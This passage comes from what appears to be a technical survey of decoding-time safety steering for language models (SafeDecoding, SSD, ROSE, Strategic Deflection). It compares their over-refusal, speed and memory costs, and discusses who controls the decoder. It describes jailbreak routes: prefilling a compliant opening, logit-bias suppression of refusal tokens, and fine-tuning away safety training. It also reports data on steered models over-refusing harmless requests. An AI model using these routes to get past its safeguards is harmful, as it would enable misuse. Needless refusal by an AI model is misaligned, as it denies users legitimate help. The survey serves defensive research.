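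The gap suggests that many of SafeDecoding's answers sounded like refusals but still helped. At least 93 of the 250 answers must have contained a listed phrase without being judged refusals, compared with at least 17 for the undefended model. Such an answer might contain an apology and a refusal to encourage violence, followed by instructions for ending the process. This is an inference from the totals, since the study doesn't report the overlap. Some of the phrases may have appeared in ordinary sentences, and the judge may have been lenient.

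If the inference is right, these answers resemble the ones that refuse a harmful request and then comply. In both cases, steering changes the opening, but the request still shapes what follows. Steering would then reduce helpfulness on harmless requests less than string matching implies. But the user still has to read an apology, or even a suggestion that they meant harm, before getting an answer, and a count of refusals would not capture that.

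Howard and colleagues found much more over-refusal when they tested SafeDecoding on Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 2. The model answered 88.5% of the harmless XSTest requests without steering and 56.2% with it. Steering lowered the share answered by 54 percentage points on the harmless requests in JailbreakBench and by 22 points on those in WildJailbreak. A panel of judge models graded the answers, so stock phrases alone can't explain these losses. The researchers also counted garbled answers as failures, but steering is unlikely to have garbled many, since it stopped after two tokens and the model then continued under the same sampling method.

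The loss on XSTest was therefore about 32 percentage points in the study by Howard and colleagues and 8 in the study by Wang and colleagues. Howard and colleagues had to use a mismatched expert, which may have increased over-refusal, and the two studies also differed in temperature and in how they judged refusals. A developer would need to measure over-refusal again for each combination of model and expert.

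Steering can also make an overly cautious model more willing to answer. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested several methods that do this by changing hidden states rather than logits. All of them reduced over-refusal while preserving general ability and refusals of plain harmful requests, but they made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A second adjustment to correct SafeDecoding's over-refusal could have the same effect, and testing only plain requests could miss it.

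### Time per token

SafeDecoding adds little time because the expert runs for only two tokens. In a 100-token answer, two extra passes through a model of the same size would add about 2%, plus the time the expert takes to process the prompt. The table gives Wang and colleagues' measurements of average time per token as a multiple of the undefended model's. Xu and colleagues had reported the same values for SafeDecoding on Vicuna and Llama-2-7B.

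| Model | SafeDecoding | SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.02 | 0.71 |

For comparison, Xu and colleagues found that rewording the user's prompt before answering raised the time per token to 1.80 times normal for Vicuna and 2.15 times normal for Llama 2.

SSD's speed depends on how often the drafted tokens match the decoder's choices. If TinyLlama drafts three tokens, each taking a quarter as long as a pass through the main model, and each has an 80% chance of matching the decoder's choice, one round produces 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 tokens on average. The round takes as long as 1.75 passes through the main model, so the time per token is about 72% of normal. If the chance of a match falls to 40%, as it might when the two models disagree about a harmful request, a round produces 1.56 tokens on average and the time per token rises to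 about 112% of normal.

SSD saves more time with the 13-billion-parameter model because TinyLlama is smaller and faster relative to it. These savings are measured against ordinary decoding, so a service that already uses speculative decoding would already have much of the benefit and might not get any faster by adding SSD.

Measuring time per answer instead of time per token can make over-refusal look like efficiency. Howard and colleagues found that SafeDecoding cut the typical response time on JailbreakBench to about 30% of normal. The time fell because SafeDecoding refused about 63% of the requests the model would otherwise have answered, and these refusals usually ended after around 30 tokens instead of running to the 128-token maximum. Across all three of their test sets, SafeDecoding took 1.04 times as long as ordinary sampling.

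Methods that steer throughout the answer can be slower. ROSE needs a second pass for every token, though hardware that processes both prompts together may reduce the delay. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) describes a method that filters candidate tokens as the model writes. On one set of test prompts, it generated about 70 tokens per second at the lightest settings and 40 at the most demanding. Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 80 had a fairly small effect on speed. Most of the slowdown came from raising another setting, which also affected how many answers the method changed.

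### Memory for a second model

The time figures leave out the memory needed for a second model. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes. A separate expert of the same size would double this, even though SafeDecoding uses it for only two tokens per answer. Howard and colleagues ran the expert on a second graphics processor.

SafeDecoding can sometimes run without a full second copy of the model. Its experts consist of the original model plus a small set of added weights, so a server could keep one copy of the original and apply the added weights only for the expert's predictions. The server would still have to process each prompt twice. Howard and colleagues could not share one copy this way because their expert and main model came from different versions of Llama.

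SSD's expert model needs about 2.2 gigabytes of memory, which adds 16% to the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model and 8% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The expert also has to stay active for the whole answer and store its own calculations for the text so far. ROSE needs no second model, but it stores two sets of these calculations for the main model, and they grow with the length of the conversation.

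## Who has to control the decoder for steering to protect anyone?

Steering can prevent misuse only if someone other than the attacker controls the decoder. Steering happens in the software that runs the model and doesn't change the weights. A company that hosts a model can therefore steer every answer, while anyone who downloads the weights can run them without steering. Developer interfaces give customers partial control by letting them change some decoding settings. Anthropic has narrowed those settings and, starting with its Claude 4.6 models (February 2026), no longer accepts prefilled answers. With downloaded weights, any lasting protection has to come from training. One method, Strategic Deflection, trains a model to answer harmlessly even when it can't refuse.

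| Deployment | What the user can change | What steering can still protect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | The messages | Every answer, as far as the method works |
| Developer interface | The messages and some decoding settings | Answers for which those settings leave the steering intact |
| Downloaded weights | Everything, including the weights | Other people, if whoever runs the model keeps steering on |

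### Hosted chat

In a chat app, the user sends messages and the provider's servers generate the answers. The user can reword a request or ask it again, but can't write the first tokens of the answer or change their scores. Steering that covers only those first tokens therefore applies to every answer, even if the user's message contains harmful text.

The provider can also keep its settings secret. Xu and colleagues suggested randomising the steering, which would be pointless if the attacker ran the decoder. When a new attack becomes known, the provider can change the settings for all users at once.

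Controlling the decoder isn't enough to make steering effective, though. Zhao and colleagues controlled it in their tests, and SafeDecoding still did little to make Qwen2.5-7B safer.

### Developer interfaces and user-set logit bias

Developers who build products on a hosted model access it through an API, while their users usually see only a chat window. Steering set up by the developer can therefore protect against misuse by those users, much as it would in hosted chat. It can't protect against misuse by the developer, who is free to leave it out, so only the provider can enforce steering on developers.

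OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* still lists the user-set logit bias. Values near the bottom of its range ban a token, and values near the top make it the only choice. The page describes no way to limit the bias to the start of an answer, so a developer who used it to encourage refusals would be steering the whole answer, and small biases add up over many tokens. To steer only the opening, the developer would have to request a few tokens with the bias and then have the model continue from them without it, which is a form of prefilling.

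Anyone who can set a logit bias can use it to suppress refusals, so a provider that relies on steering has to limit its customers' control over refusal tokens. A required output format can also prevent refusals if it leaves no room for them. OpenAI lets developers require a strict format but returns refusals in a separate field, so they don't have to fit that format.

Not every model accepts a logit bias. OpenAI warns that support for settings can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In July 2025, Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported on reasoning models. In May 2026, Microsoft still documented the setting in its general reference. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reject requests to switch reasoning off, so if the 2025 restriction still applies, customers can't set a logit bias on these models.

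According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 return an error if a developer changes the default temperature or either of the two limits on which tokens the decoder considers. This restricts defenders as well as attackers, since a developer can't choose greedy decoding to keep refusals consistent.

A provider can also enforce safeguards that don't change token scores. Anthropic runs classifiers on requests to Claude Fable 5 and on its answers during generation. If a classifier declines a request, the interface reports a refusal, whether or not the model would have written one. Like steering, this kind of detection depends on the provider running the software.

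### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefilling

Anthropic used to promote prefilling as a feature. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for skipping introductions, producing structured data and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The sample code used a Claude 3.5 model from June 2024.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, 2026, doesn't support prefilling. A copy of the *Model Migration Guide* for Claude developers lists the same restriction for Sonnet 4.6, released twelve days later. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also return an error if a request includes a prefilled answer. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that this still applies to Fable 5.1 and advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

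The restriction came with new models, so some older ones may have kept accepting prefilled answers while Anthropic hosted them. Anthropic has been retiring these older models, and in June 2026 it withdrew Claude Sonnet 4, which Zhang and colleagues had found vulnerable to prefilling.

The withdrawal of prefilling helps any defence that acts on the opening of an answer, because the model has to write that opening itself. The release notes give no reason for the change, so safety may not have been the motive. The reason may have been partly technical, since newer Claude models reason before they answer, which fits poorly with an answer that someone else has already begun.

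Anthropic has since restricted other ways of shaping an answer. *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists forced tool use among the requests that now return an error. Forcing tool use made the model produce a tool call, which is a structured instruction to another program, instead of an ordinary reply. Developers can still require a fixed output format.

Another restriction concerns the model's reasoning, which often determines whether a reasoning model refuses. When a developer sends earlier reasoning back to a newer Claude model, the interface checks that the conversation before that reasoning hasn't changed. On Claude Fable 5.2, this check applies to every account. Anthropic says its purpose is to prevent competitors from using its models' output to train their own. Access limits introduced for other purposes can therefore make refusals harder to bypass, but a provider could also relax those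 limits for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Downloaded weights

A file of model weights doesn't contain a decoder. The person who downloads it chooses the software that turns logits into text, so steering happens only if that person adds it. A developer could publish a safety expert alongside the weights and recommend using both, but couldn't make anyone do so. Any-Depth Alignment, which checks the answer during generation, and the threshold for a refusal token have the same weakness.

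Struppek and colleagues note that anyone running a model locally can disable its external safeguards. They used prefilling to get harmful answers from every open-weight model they tested, often with success rates above 95%.

Steering can still be useful with open weights, as long as the person trying to misuse the model isn't the one running it. A school that runs a downloaded model for its students controls the decoder just as a commercial provider would, and can prevent students from using prefilling and logit bias. Steering can also protect someone who runs a model at home and doesn't want harmful answers.

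Steering a hosted model prevents less harm overall when an open-weight model can give the same harmful help, because a determined attacker can switch to that model and avoid the steering.

### Training a model to deflect

An attacker who controls the decoder can suppress refusals at any point in an answer. Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) point out in *Strategic Deflection* that this also undermines recovery training, which teaches a model to break off a harmful answer with a refusal. Their method instead trains the model to give a harmless answer on a related subject. For example, when asked for ideas for stealing from a museum, the model describes how museums protect their collections.

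Steering the opening reduces harm by raising *r*, the probability of a refusal opening. An attacker who controls the decoder can hold *r* near zero, so the overall harm rate is almost equal to $h_C$, the harm rate after other openings. Strategic Deflection tries to lower $h_C$, so it can work even if the response never opens with a refusal.

Rachidy and colleagues had GPT-4o turn each of 100 harmful requests into a harmless question on the same topic. They combined the requests with 34 compliant opening phrases to make 3,400 examples. Each example contains the harmful request and two answers that begin with the same phrase. The preferred answer continues with a reply to the harmless question, and the rejected one continues with the harmful information. The researchers used 85% of the examples for training and the rest to monitor training.

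For a request *x*, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

where π is the model's probability for an answer, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are fixed weights. The first term rewards the model for making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. Both answers begin with the same opening *o*, so the probability of that opening cancels:

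$$\log\pi(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi(y^-\mid x)=\log\pi(c^+\mid x,o)-\log\pi(c^-\mid x,o)$$

Here $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the two continuations. The first term can therefore improve only by changing what the model writes after a compliant opening, which is the part of the answer that ordinary safety training changes least.

The second term raises the probability of the whole preferred answer, including its compliant opening. This could make the model refuse less often when no one is interfering with the decoder.

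### How well deflection works

Rachidy and colleagues tested three models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, first without an attack and then with one that supplies a compliant opening and suppresses refusal words. The table gives attack success rates as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | Plain requests, before training | Plain requests, after | Logit attack, before training | Logit attack, after |
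|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 92.6% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.2% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.2% | 0.4% | 94.7% | 13.1% |

Deflection greatly reduced the attack's success on all three models, although more than a third of requests still succeeded against Llama 2. Recovery training was less effective on that model, leaving a success rate of 59.4%.

The training method mattered a great deal. The attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time against Llama-3.2-3B when the model was trained on the same examples with direct preference optimisation, a more common method. Direct preference optimisation in its standard form has no second term like the one above, which may be part of the reason. But it also measures progress against a reference copy of the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

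The trained models still usually refused plain requests. The share of answers with refusal language fell by less than two percentage points for Llama 2 and Mistral, but from 95.8% to 85.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. The second term may explain the larger drop. These figures are a poor measure of refusal because they count any answer that matches a very broad list of words, including "legal" and "consequences". Before training, 93.3% of Mistral's answers to plain requests contained a listed word and 36.2% were harmful, so at least 29% were harmful despite containing a listed word.

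General ability changed little on four benchmarks of 100 questions each. Llama 2's score on a general knowledge test fell from 0.48 to 0.46, for example, while all three models improved slightly on a truthfulness test. None of these benchmarks consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. A model could deflect such requests too, and users might find this harder to notice than a refusal. Someone who asks how to kill a computer process and gets advice on computer security may not realise that the model has misjudged the question.

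The attack used in the test also starts with a compliant opening very similar to the 34 training phrases, so deflection might work less well after a different opening. The judge counted any answer without harmful content as safe, even if it was wrong. The published answers under attack contain misspellings and broken sentences both with and without the defence, so some of the answers counted as safe may have been of little use.

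Rachidy and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to get around deflection, or whether deflection survives further training, which anyone with the weights can carry out. Deflection remains in the model when someone replaces the decoder, but a few steps of retraining might remove it. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, a few steps largely undid Llama 2's safety training.
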